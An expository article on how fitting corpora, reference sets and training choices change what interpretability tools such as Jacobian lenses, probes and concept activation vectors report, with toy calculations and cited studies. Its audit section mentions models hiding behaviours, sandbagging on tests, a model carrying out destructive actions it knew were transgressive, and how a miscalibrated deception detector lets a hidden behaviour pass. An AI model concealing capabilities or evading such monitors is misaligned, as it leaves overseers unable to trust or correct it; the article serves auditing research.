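# How data and training choices change what interpretability tools find

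## What the tools measure and which choices come first

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Developers design a language model's training, but nobody writes the rules by which the finished model picks its next word. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, and any such rules are somewhere in those numbers. Interpretability researchers build tools that turn the network's internal activity into something a person can read, such as a score, a list of words or a sentence. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard for success: people understand a network's decisions when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach another practical goal, such as controlling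 it.

Most of these tools need their own data, so a researcher first has to choose texts, examples and concepts. The output depends on those choices as well as on the model.

### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts as a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer of the model then adds to that vector twice. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) writes the two steps compactly. With x for the vector at one position:

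x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors at all earlier positions)

next x = x′ + MLP(x′)

The attention step brings in information from earlier in the text. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network that works on one position at a time. The running vector x is the *residual stream*. Because each layer adds to it rather than replacing it, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as a shared memory where different parts of the model can store and retrieve information. An *activation* is the vector the network computes at one layer for one input position, usually the value of the residual stream there.

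After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are called *logits*. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities for the next token by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total.

A real residual stream holds hundreds or thousands of numbers per position, but this example uses an invented model with three numbers, two layers and a vocabulary of "the", "mat" and "moon". The model reads the text "The cat sat on the". At the last position, the residual stream starts as (1, 0, 0). The first layer adds (0, 2, 0), which makes it (1, 2, 0), and the second adds (0, 1, 1), which makes it (1, 3, 1). The unembedding matrix takes the first number as the logit for "the", the second for "mat" and the third for "moon".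 "Mat" therefore has a logit of 3 and the other two have 1 each, so the softmax gives "mat" a probability of about 79 percent.

Any such vector is also an arrow in space, with a length and a direction. Pushing the activation along (0, 1, 0) raises the logit of "mat" and leaves the other logits unchanged, so in this toy model that direction stands for "mat". In real models, a single number in the list tends to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have to search for directions that mean something. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that such directions exist. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the weak version (some concepts are directions) has decent support, but the strong version (all of them are) is false for some models.

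### What goes into each tool and what comes out

A *probe* takes an activation and outputs a label, such as "true" for a statement or "positive" for a review. To build one, researchers collect inputs, label them, record the activations and fit a small classifier. A linear probe computes w·h + b, where h is the activation and w and b are fitted, and outputs yes when the result is above zero. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe can find only a concept that somebody has already defined and labelled. They also note that a probe detects a correlation, so even one that works well does not establish that the network uses the information.

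Researchers compute a *concept direction* from two sets of examples, one with the concept and one without. The direction is a vector, commonly the difference between the two sets' average activations, and researchers measure how far a new activation points along it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* illustrates linear probes with three neurons. Activations for cats in various contexts average (0.8, 0, 0.35), and the arrow from (0, 0, 0) to that point is a candidate for the cat direction. Starting the arrow at zero is a choice. If ordinary text averaged (0.5, 0, 0.3), the arrow from there to the cat average would be (0.3, 0, 0.05), about 14 degrees away from the first. The examples that supply the starting point are the *reference set*.

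A lens turns one activation into a ranked list of tokens. The *logit lens* applies the model's own unembedding to an intermediate activation, skipping the remaining layers. In the toy model, the activation after the first layer is (1, 2, 0), so "mat" already ranks first, with a score of 2. This method works only if a direction represents the same thing at every layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which corrects for changes between layers. It uses the later layers' average response to small changes to map the activation to the final layer before applying the unembedding. Computing that average requires a corpus of text, whereas the logit lens requires only the model.

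A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, converts an activation into a short list of active features, with a strength for each. Its encoder turns the activation into a very long list of entries, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up one learned direction per active entry. A good dictionary for the toy model would rebuild (1, 2, 0) as one unit of a "the" feature and two units of a "mat" feature. Researchers don't specify the features in advance. They name them afterwards, often by reading the inputs that activate each one most. Which features the autoencoder learns depends heavily on the text it was trained on.

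An *ablation* measures how a running model's behaviour changes when a researcher replaces a component's activity with a baseline value. Because this is an intervention, it provides causal evidence that a probe cannot. In the toy model, setting the first layer's contribution to zero while holding the second layer's addition fixed lowers the logit of "mat" from 3 to 1. Replacing the first layer's contribution with its average over other text, say (0, 1.5, 0), lowers the logit only to 2.5. The measured effect of this layer on the same prompt is therefore 2 or 0.5, depending on the baseline.

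An *activation oracle* takes in activations together with a question and puts out an answer in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a language model for this on questions about a model's standing instructions, on yes-or-no classification, and on predicting the tokens before or after the recorded ones. The question contains placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, where the oracle's own vector is h, they add an activation v after rescaling it:

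h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The double bars stand for length. The oracle therefore receives the direction of v but not its original length. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) makes clear that a wrong answer is ambiguous, because the activation may lack the information, or may contain it while the oracle fails to put it into words.

### A finding as a function of its inputs

These descriptions have a common form:

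finding = F(model, tool, fitting data, concepts), where model = Train(training data, training method)

A researcher chooses a tool, the data to fit it on and the concepts to look for. These choices affect the finding, and so do the choices made in training the model.

| Upstream choice | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Text for averaging | Which typical effect of an activation a J-lens displays |
| Reference set | Which contrast a concept direction captures |
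| Baseline | What counts as the absence of a component in an ablation |
| Training and labelling text for an SAE | Which features exist, and what people call them |
| Labelled examples for a probe | Which of several correlated properties the probe separates |
| Question-and-answer pairs for an oracle | Which facts the oracle can put into words |
| Concepts and word lists | Which answers are possible at all |
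| Training of the examined model | How, and how strongly, a behaviour shows in the activations |

Training the model differs from the other choices because it changes the object under study. If a researcher refits a lens on different text and gets different words for the same stored activation, the difference comes from the lens, since the model hasn't changed. Retraining the model changes its activations, so the new words may correctly describe a different network.

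*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) applies this argument to circuits, the sub-networks that researchers believe are responsible for a particular task. It describes a circuit as "a compound effect of the estimation pipeline" rather than a product of the model alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) generalizes the idea. It defines an interpretability task by a distribution of questions about the network, a class of allowed explanations, and a measure of error, and the best explanation as the one with the lowest average error over the questions.

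The paper argues that this does not make findings subjective, and that seems right. Once the three ingredients are fixed, which explanation does best is a fact about the network and the task together, although several explanations may tie. A realist might still object that a network implements one particular algorithm, and that a finding should be about that algorithm only. But a realist also needs evidence that singles out the algorithm, and whether the evidence does so depends on which questions the researcher asked. A more awkward problem, which the paper concedes, is that a researcher can choose a task that makes her favourite explanation win, because the framework requires only that she report the choice.

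### Noise that shrinks and shifts that stay

A finding can change when a study is repeated because of *sampling noise* or a *shift* between sources. Sampling noise arises because the researcher draws a limited number of examples, so another draw from the same source would give a slightly different average. A shift occurs when she draws the examples from a different source.

Sampling noise has a well-understood size. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats an interpretability score as an average over a declared population of inputs and interventions, and applies a standard bound to it. For independent scores between 0 and 1, with a sample size n chosen in advance, the sample average lies within

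√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the population average with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05) that is 0.14 for a hundred examples and 0.014 for ten thousand. Cutting the margin to a tenth takes a hundred times the data.

Now some invented numbers. A tool scores each text from 0 to 1 for how far a model's activations point toward "deception". Averaged over all news articles the score would be 0.30, and over all customer-service chats it would be 0.45. If each sample average lands on its true value, the 95 percent intervals are these:

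| Examples from each source | News articles | Chats |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 to 0.44 | 0.31 to 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 to 0.34 | 0.41 to 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 to 0.31 | 0.44 to 0.46 |

With a hundred examples, the intervals overlap, and a researcher could attribute the 0.15 gap between the sources to chance. Ten thousand examples reduce the noise enough to rule that out, but they don't change the gap. If she had sampled only news, she would have a very precise estimate of 0.30 and no sign that the other source gives 0.45. Bootstrapping, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the same dataset, would not reveal the difference, because every resample comes from the same articles. Pooling the sources doesn't help much either, because an even mixture averages 0.375, which is correct for the mixture but not for each source alone.

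The same is true of data used to fit a tool. As examples are added, a concept direction converges to a fixed vector, but which vector it converges to depends on where the examples come from.

The scores of 0.30 and 0.45 are both correct for their sources, but it is a mistake to report that "the model's deception score is 0.30" without naming the source. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this kind of fault as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the quantity the claim is about. It lists variation across datasets separately, as estimation error. That is reasonable for datasets from one source, but somewhat confusing for datasets from different sources, because it wrongly suggests that more data would solve the problem. Asiaee explains more clearly that changing the population changes the claim, and recommends that researchers report results for a small family of populations.

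The one way to make a shift behave like noise is to treat the sources themselves as the sample. A researcher who wants the average over many kinds of text can draw fifty kinds at random. Her uncertainty about that average will shrink as she samples more kinds, but not if she only adds ten thousand more news articles.

### Why this matters in an audit

This matters outside the laboratory because interpretability tools are now part of alignment auditing, which *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) defines as investigating AI systems to uncover hidden or unintended behaviours. Auditing is hard when a model does not admit to the behaviour when asked. The model's conduct alone may not settle the question either. The AI developer Anthropic warns of deploying systems that are "right for the wrong reasons", which satisfy a test while violating its intent. Auditors therefore examine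 the models' internals as well. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model and its safety tests, lists activation oracles and sparse autoencoder features among the methods in its alignment assessment. Anthropic's later assessment of the model Mythos 5 relies on interpretability analyses for its claim that the model was aware that certain destructive actions were transgressive while it carried them out.

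A claim like that can be wrong in either direction. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) study models that conceal their capabilities during testing, and their definition of detection requires avoiding both missed cases and false alarms. After a miss, a developer may release a dangerous model with fewer safeguards than it needs. A false alarm leads people to repair a model that has nothing wrong with it, and repeated false alarms give them a reason to ignore the next one.

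The invented deception scores show how a shift produces both errors. An auditor learns that honest models average 0.30 on news articles and sets the alarm at 0.40. She then audits an honest model on chats, where it averages 0.45, and the alarm goes off. Collecting more chats only makes her more confident in the false finding. A second auditor calibrates on chats and sets the alarm at 0.55. He then uses news articles to audit a model whose hidden behaviour raises its score by 0.20 on both kinds of text. The model averages 0.50 and passes, though it would have averaged 0.65 on chats and failed.

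The obvious remedy is to test the tool on models whose honesty is already known, but for deception few such models are available. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as honest or strategically deceptive, because the label is a claim about what the model believes and wants. Auditors often use *model organisms* instead, which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known behaviour. But how researchers train these models is another upstream choice that affects how well auditing tools work, so *AuditBench* recommends evaluating the tools on models from several training set-ups.

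## Choosing the text a lens is averaged over

The Jacobian lens works better than the logit lens on earlier layers, but it has to be averaged over a corpus. The researcher's choice of corpus can determine which words the lens shows.

### From a derivative to a list of words

Take the residual stream h at layer ℓ and token position t, and nudge it by a small vector δ. The remaining layers carry the nudge forward. It shifts the final-layer residual stream at position t and also at later positions t′, because attention passes information along the text. For a small nudge, the shift is close to linear:

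change in h_final(t′) ≈ K · δ, where K = ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

K is the Jacobian, a square matrix of derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is how much the i-th number in the final vector changes per unit of change in the j-th number of the intermediate vector.

In the toy model of the previous section, the activation after the first layer was (1, 2, 0), and the second layer added (0, 1, 1). Suppose the second layer does this by adding half of the second number to both the second and the third. A nudge of 1 to the second number then moves the final vector by (0, 1.5, 0.5), and nudges to the other two numbers pass through unchanged:

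| | from 1st | from 2nd | from 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| to 1st | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| to 2nd | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| to 3rd | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Multiplying this K by (1, 2, 0) gives (1, 3, 1), the model's actual logits, whereas the logit lens gave (1, 2, 0). The match is exact only because the invented layer is linear. Real layers are nonlinear, so K differs from one text to the next, but a lens needs a single matrix.

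*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gets one by averaging. For each layer:

J_ℓ = average of K over positions t, positions t′ ≥ t, and prompts

The default corpus is 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, drawn from a distribution that resembles pretraining text. To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by J_ℓ, applies the model's own final normalization (a rescaling step) and unembedding matrix W_U, and turns the scores into probabilities:

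lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm( J_ℓ h_ℓ ) )

The result ranks the whole vocabulary, and she looks at the top few tokens. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. She computes J_ℓ once per layer and then uses it on any text, including text quite unlike the corpus. The formula also extrapolates far beyond small changes, since K describes only their effects and the readout applies J_ℓ to the entire activation.

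### What averaging removes

The lens uses a Jacobian averaged over many prompts instead of the Jacobian of the prompt under study. According to the paper, a single prompt's Jacobian mixes the model's general disposition to put a concept into words with that prompt's particular use of the concept. Averaging should keep the disposition and cancel out the rest.

Averaging works for effects that are incidental to one prompt. But if an effect differs systematically between kinds of text, the average depends on the mixture. For example, a direction might raise the logit of "great" by 2 in sincere text and lower it by 2 in sarcastic text.

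| Corpus | Calculation | Averaged effect on "great" |
|---|---|---|
| 90% sincere, 10% sarcastic | 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 | +1.6 |
| 10% sincere, 90% sarcastic | 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 2 | −1.6 |
| Half and half | 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 | 0 |

The same direction in the same model can appear to push "great" up the list, push it down or leave it where it is, depending on which texts the lens is averaged over. An average of zero is perhaps the most misleading result, because the direction has a sizeable effect in every text. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians it averages, and illustrates this difference in four open language models.

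As with the invented deception scores, averaging over more text from the same source makes the estimate of +1.6 more precise but doesn't move it closer to −1.6.

### One activation, three languages

Nobody has counted how many directions in a real model behave like the invented one, but He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested the consequence in *Sparse Readout Prism*. They fitted Jacobian lenses on text in different languages, applied them to the same stored activations and compared the top tokens. They call the dependence of these tokens on the fitting text *corpus conditionality*.

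They used two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B from Alibaba and Ministral-3-8B from the French company Mistral AI. They averaged each lens over 100 texts in one language from C4, a large collection of web pages. For the English–Chinese comparisons, they read the last position of 80 prompts at four layers. On Ministral, they also fitted two lenses per language on separate sets of texts to see how often the top token changes when only the sample changes. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which two lenses have different top tokens.

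| Pair of lenses | Earliest layer tested | Second | Third | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, English and Chinese, first pair | 100 | 85 | 66 | 64 |
| Ministral, English and Chinese, second pair | 100 | 85 | 70 | 65 |
| Ministral, English and English | 8 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Ministral, Chinese and Chinese | 10 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Qwen, English and Chinese | 80 | 66 | 51 | 62 |
| Qwen, English and German | 80 | 78 | 50 | 29 |

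The same-language rows give the noise floor. Swapping one set of texts for another in the same language changes the top token on at most 8 percent of prompts for English and 10 percent for Chinese. Swapping English texts for Chinese ones changes it on 64 to 100 percent. That gap is too wide for chance in the choice of texts to be a serious explanation on Ministral. The Qwen evidence is a little weaker because He and colleagues made only one fit per language there, which leaves no same-language noise floor for comparison.

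The German comparison suggests that the lenses differ in more than the writing system they favour, since German and English share an alphabet and the researchers left out cognates, words that look alike in both languages. Script also changes between the English and Chinese lenses. For each of the 80 Qwen prompts, He and colleagues noted the most common script among the top tokens across layers. On 39 prompts it was Latin for the English lens and Chinese for the Chinese lens. Control prompts whose expected answer was a digit or a proper noun written the same way in both languages showed no such split. So the corpus seems to affect which translation of an answer appears more than it corrupts the answer.

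The problem also affects lenses fitted without Jacobians. Lenses fitted to English and Chinese text by ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a linear map to examples, disagreed on 94 percent of Qwen prompts at one layer and 24 percent at the latest layer tested.

### Does the model think in English?

The choice of text matters most for a claim that people have drawn from lenses for years, that multilingual models do their intermediate work in English. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 is asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small") and answers 大 ("big"). At intermediate layers, the lens lists the English words "big", "bigger" and "Chinese" alongside the Chinese answer. The paper suggests that the model "in some sense" thinks in English and keeps track of the language it should translate into.

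He et al. describe a similar case in which changing the corpus changes the result. A Chinese prompt says that the capital of China is Beijing and asks for the capital of the UK. At layer 26 of Qwen, the lens fitted on English text ranks "London" first, while the lens fitted on Chinese text ranks 伦敦 ("London" in Chinese) first for the same activation. A researcher with only the English lens would report that the model works in English on Chinese questions, and one with only the Chinese lens would report that it works in Chinese. Neither would have evidence for the claim, because the language of the top token depends on the fitting text. If Anthropic's pretraining-like corpus is mostly English, as such text usually is, we should expect English words in its lens's readouts whether or not the model works in English.

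Anthropic's paper gives two further pieces of evidence that don't depend on the readout alone. In the first, the researchers replaced the activation's components along the "big" and "bigger" directions with components along "long" and "longer", and the model's answer changed from 大 to 长 ("long"). The model therefore uses whatever lies along those directions, but the experiment doesn't show whether that content is English. The directions come from the fitted lens and are named after English tokens, so a direction called "big" might carry the idea of bigness in no particular language. Repeating the swap with the 大 and 长 directions of a lens fitted on Chinese would help, because equal success would suggest that the two lenses label the same concept in different languages.

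The second is harder to dismiss because the logit lens also listed "opposite" and then "big" or "large" before the final answer in a side-by-side comparison on a multilingual prompt. The logit lens has no fitting corpus, so the English words in its output can't come from one.

But a lens without a corpus doesn't give a stable language either. He and colleagues applied the logit lens to a smaller Qwen model reading the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* in English. At layer 18, on the second "it" of "It was the best of times, it", the top token was 最差, Chinese for "worst". If English tokens showed that one model thinks in English, this token would show that the Qwen model thinks partly in Chinese. It would be odd to accept either conclusion from the tokens alone, and He and colleagues say that the language of the tokens does not establish the language of the computation.

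### What the different words have in common

If "London" and 伦敦 are two labels for one thing, it should be possible to find that thing. This is the purpose of He and colleagues' method, the Sparse Readout Prism. Each token has its own row in the unembedding matrix, so a plain token ranking treats "London" and 伦敦 as unrelated. The method trains a sparse autoencoder on those rows. It rewrites each row w as a sum of shared feature directions plus a leftover:

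w = μ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + r

Here μ is the average row, each d is a feature direction, each z is the token's coefficient on that feature (nearly all are zero), and r is the remainder not captured by the features. A token's score is the dot product of its row with the vector g that the lens passes to the unembedding, so the score is a sum of corresponding terms, and feature i contributes zᵢ(dᵢ · g).

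Top tokens can differ while their support stays the same. In an invented example, "London" consists of 3 units of a British-capital feature and 1 unit of a Latin-script feature, and 伦敦 consists of 3 units of the same capital feature and 1 unit of a Chinese-script feature.

| | Capital | Latin script | Chinese script | Score of "London" | Score of 伦敦 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English lens | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
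| Chinese lens | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

The middle columns show g's alignment with each feature. The winner changes, but 6 of its 7 points come from the capital feature both times.

Something like this happens in the real London example, where one feature contributes most to both top tokens, and it is fairly common. At layer 26 of Qwen, the English and Chinese lenses put different tokens first on 51 percent of prompts, but the same feature contributed most to both top scores on 75 percent. The 75 percent includes prompts where the lenses agreed on the top token. Among only the cases where they disagreed, pooled over layers, the same feature contributed most in 44 percent on Qwen and 60 to 61 percent on Ministral. The full lists of contributions were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.70 between English and Chinese lenses, where 1 means identical profiles and 0 means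 unrelated ones. Different concepts from the same family of tasks scored below 0.10, so the overlap isn't just due to features that turn up everywhere. Two lenses fitted on the same language scored 0.98 to 0.99 on Ministral, so the corpus still changes the strengths of the features considerably.

How much this helps a lens reading depends on the layer. In the English–Chinese comparison, the dominant feature at the earliest layer tested matched on only 26 percent of Qwen prompts and 44 percent of Ministral prompts. These low rates matter because researchers have the most reason to prefer a fitted lens over the logit lens at earlier layers.

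The features deserve some trust. Across six models, the Prism reproduced between 72 and 81 percent of tested score differences with the right sign and an error below half, beating the best simpler method by 9 to 17 points. Groups of eight features could also distinguish the senses of ambiguous words in new sentences, with 90 percent balanced accuracy on one Qwen model, compared with 41 percent with shuffled training labels. Still, the features depend on how the Prism's dictionary is trained. Two dictionaries can reproduce the same score but divide it differently among their features. And although the dictionary is independent of the text used to fit the lens, its training recipe uses English passages to decide which rows to sample more often and which errors to penalize. A dictionary trained with Chinese passages might separate features differently.

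This is a reason for lens users to read top tokens by meaning and to be cautious about drawing conclusions from their form. An automatic check against a list of English words, for example, would miss 伦敦 ("London").

### More text and different text

When lens papers discuss the corpus, they usually discuss its size. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* varied the number of prompts from 1 to 1,000 and scored each lens by how often it listed a known unspoken step of the model's reasoning and by how much the output changed when the researchers removed the corresponding direction. Ten prompts were enough to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's final predictions. More prompts improved the scores modestly.

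Using fewer prompts saves computation. He and colleagues needed about 11 hours on one graphics processor to fit a lens for Qwen3.5-9B on 100 prompts, and they estimate about 110 hours for 1,000. But a score that levels off after ten prompts shows only that more text of the same kind adds little. Anthropic's researchers tried restricting the data, for example by dropping the first few tokens of each sequence or the positions just before punctuation, and found no meaningful improvement. Those two restrictions filter positions within the same corpus, so they don't test text of another kind. The lens's words could also have changed even though the lens didn't get meaningfully better.

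The comparison of 100 with 300 texts per lens separates size from content more cleanly. These are the percentages of Qwen prompts with different top tokens:

| Pair of lenses | Texts per lens | Layer 21 | Layer 24 | Layer 26 | Layer 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese | 100 | 80 | 66 | 51 | 62 |
| English and Chinese | 300 | 79 | 61 | 54 | 64 |
| English and German | 100 | 80 | 78 | 50 | 29 |
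| English and German | 300 | 87 | 78 | 51 | 27 |

Tripling the number of texts left the disagreement about the same, though sampling noise should have shrunk noticeably. The script split did become less frequent with 300 texts, so the count of 39 in 80 is probably due in part to the small samples.

Huang and Wang (2026) found similar evidence on size in a model that takes both images and text. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, they fitted a version of the lens to Qwen3-VL-8B with fitting sets of several sizes, and the broad organization of the layers stayed the same. But this organization is a coarse property of the geometry of the lens's directions from early to late layers, and it could stay the same even if the words at the top of the list changed completely.

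Huang and Wang also ran into another form of the mixture problem. An image usually takes up many more positions than the question about it, so a plain average over positions is mostly an average over image tokens. If there were 900 image positions and 100 text positions, for example, text would get a tenth of the weight. The researchers therefore average separately over image, text and template tokens and give each category a third of the weight. This is sensible, but other weightings are possible, and someone who downloads the finished lens can't tell from the readout which one was used.

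So far, the direct evidence that fitting text changes a lens's readings concerns the text's language. Auditors would also want to know whether its subject matter changes them. Anthropic's researchers found "fake" and "fictional" in lens readouts and took them as signs that a model recognized it was in a test. He and colleagues propose checking how far such inferences depend on the corpus by holding the language and task fixed, varying how often the fitting text discusses oversight, and comparing the readings of identical activations. Until someone runs that experiment, an auditor can at least fit a second lens on new text from the same source and a third on text from another source. Words that change only in the third lens's readings do so because of the choice of source.

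### Which directions survive the average

Two mathematical papers help to explain why the source matters so much. Ostrow and colleagues ask how strongly the averaged matrix J responds to a given direction v, and they split the answer into three factors:

length of Jv = magnitude × lag coherence × context coherence

Magnitude is the average size of the response to a push along the direction v. Lag coherence, between 0 and 1, measures whether the response keeps pointing the same way at later token positions. A direction that represents the document's topic would score high, while one that represents the current word's part of speech would score low. Context coherence, also between 0 and 1, measures whether the response points the same way in different texts. A direction stands out in the lens only if all three are high.

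The "great" example fits this exactly if its effect stays constant over later positions. The magnitude is 2 for every corpus. The lengths are 1.6 for each lopsided corpus and 0 for the even one, so context coherence is 1.6/2 = 0.8 for the lopsided corpora and 0 for the even one. Context coherence therefore depends on both the direction and the corpus. Because length has no sign, it is the same for the two lopsided corpora even though they give the direction opposite meanings.

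Averaging can nearly cancel effects even when they aren't opposites. If a push produces a response of length 2 in each of a hundred texts, and the responses are all orthogonal to each other, their average has length 0.2. The lens's designers wanted this washing out, but it also means that a concept can be missing from the readout because the model uses it differently in different texts.

Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers trained on an artificial task much like the sarcasm example. The model had to track three hidden states, and an extra signal indicated whether a state appeared as it was or flipped to its opposite. The first state was never flipped, the second was flipped an eighth of the time, and the third was flipped half the time. The lens ranked them in that order, as predicted. But the half-flipped state did not vanish, and its context coherence was much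 higher than the theory gives for an ideal predictor. This suggests that the trained network had partly undone the flip and stored the state in a form that works in either context. Cancellation may therefore be milder in real models than it is with the invented numbers.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, arrive at corpus dependence by another route. They prove that if activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear fit to the later layers:

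average of K = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

where f stands for the later layers' computation and Cov for covariance over the corpus. Suppose the later layers simply square one number, so that f(h) = h² and the derivative is 2h. On a corpus where h scatters around 1, the average slope is 2. On a corpus where it scatters around −1, the average slope is −2. Each is the best straight line for its own corpus. Here the two corpora disagree without any sarcasm or flipped signals, just because their activations sit on different parts of a curve, and English and Chinese text could plausibly do the same.

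Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are known to be far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues allow for this with an explicit error term and find that it shrinks toward the final layers. Results from He and colleagues suggest that the error is not small. On the same English corpus, the Jacobian lens and the ridge regression lens ranked different tokens first on 49 to 92 percent of prompts, though some of this disagreement may arise because the Jacobian lens also counts effects on later positions.

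Yan and colleagues measured the size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions and found that a small share of pairs accounts for most of the total, so pairs do not contribute equally to the average. Some of these strong pairs are neighbouring positions, where the model is preparing its next token, and others involve a few positions that influence, or draw on, many others. Huang and Wang report that keeping only the strongest pairs improved the lens's recall of intermediate concepts on five of six tasks in Qwen3-8B. A small part of the corpus can also reverse a reading if its effect is strong enough. If the sarcastic tenth of the first corpus lowered "great" by 20 instead of 2, the average would be 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2, and the lens would read the direction as lowering "great", even though most of the text was sincere. Knowing what a corpus contains is therefore not quite enough to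 predict its effect on a lens.

No one has yet tested either theory by changing the corpus in a full-sized model. Ostrow and colleagues fitted their lenses for open models on a single dataset and say it is unclear how a different dataset would change the lenses. Measuring the context coherence of the same directions on English and Chinese text would show whether cancellation explains what He and colleagues saw.

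## Choosing the reference examples for a concept direction

Researchers fit a Jacobian lens on a single body of text, but a concept direction depends on two sets of examples, one of the concept and a reference set for comparison. People tend to choose the concept examples carefully and fill the reference set with whatever examples are available. In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) call the choice of reference set "rather arbitrary" and say that earlier work largely overlooked its effect.

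### Two ways to compute the direction

The simpler method is the difference of means:

v = μ_C − μ_R

Here μ_C is the average activation on the concept examples and μ_R the average on the reference examples.

The other method trains a linear probe to tell the two sets of activations apart. The probe's boundary is the flat surface where w·h + b is zero. The vector w is the boundary's *normal*, meaning it is perpendicular to that surface, and it points to the concept's side. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced this vector as the *concept activation vector*, or CAV. It lets a researcher specify a concept after the model is trained, using only a set of examples.

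The two methods treat spread differently. Suppose the concept's mean exceeds the reference mean by 1 in each of two uncorrelated numbers, whose variances are 1 and 4. The difference of means is (1, 1). Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard classifier, divides each difference by that number's variance and gives (1, 0.25). A strong penalty on large weights makes the two directions nearly the same. Schnoor and colleagues show that, for sets of equal size, ridge regression with such a penalty gives approximately half the difference of means.

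The best-known use of these vectors is TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. It asks whether a concept pushes a classifier toward a class, for example whether stripes push it toward "zebra". For an input x with activation h(x), let g_k be the rest of the network's computation of the score for class k. The sensitivity of x to the concept is

S(x) = ∇g_k(h(x)) · v

This is the rate at which the class score rises when the activation moves along v. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which it is positive:

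TCAV = (inputs of class k with S(x) > 0) / (all inputs of class k)

If 90 of 100 zebra pictures have a positive sensitivity to stripes, the score is 0.9. A score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect.

### How far more reference examples help

Labelled concept examples are scarce. A typical concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, has about 50, whereas random pictures cost almost nothing. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, therefore hold the concept examples fixed and study what happens as the number N of random references grows. For a difference of means the derivation is short. The concept mean doesn't vary, so all the variance comes from an average of N independent references:

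total variance of v = tr(Σ) / N

Σ is the covariance matrix of the reference activations, and tr(Σ), the sum of its diagonal, is the total variance of the activation vector's entries. Using ten times as many references cuts the concept direction's variance to a tenth. For logistic regression, Wenkmann and Garreau prove the same 1/N rate for large N under fairly mild conditions.

They checked this on images, tables, text and image–text models by computing 50 vectors at each value of N from 10 to 300. They then fitted a curve of the form a/N + b to the variance. These are the values of the fitted curves for one layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier:

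| Method | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Hinge-loss classifier | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The variances can only be compared safely within a row, because the methods can produce vectors of different lengths. If variance fell exactly as 1/N, the last column would be a thirtieth of the first. The difference of means comes close to this, but the hinge-loss classifier's variance falls by little more than a third. Wenkmann and Garreau describe all the methods as following roughly 1/N, which seems to overstate how fast the variance falls for the hinge loss, the default in the original TCAV software. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) also favours the difference of means. In all 23 settings compared, directions computed from two halves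 of the data agreed better when they were computed with the difference of means than with logistic regression.

The scarce concept examples set a limit of their own. If the n concept examples are also a random sample, Schnoor and colleagues' formula for the variance has a term for each set:

total variance of v = tr(Σ_C)/n + tr(Σ_R)/N

Suppose both traces are 10 and there are 50 concept examples. Raising N from 50 to 5,000 lowers the variance from 0.4 to 0.202, and adding more references cannot bring it below 0.2.

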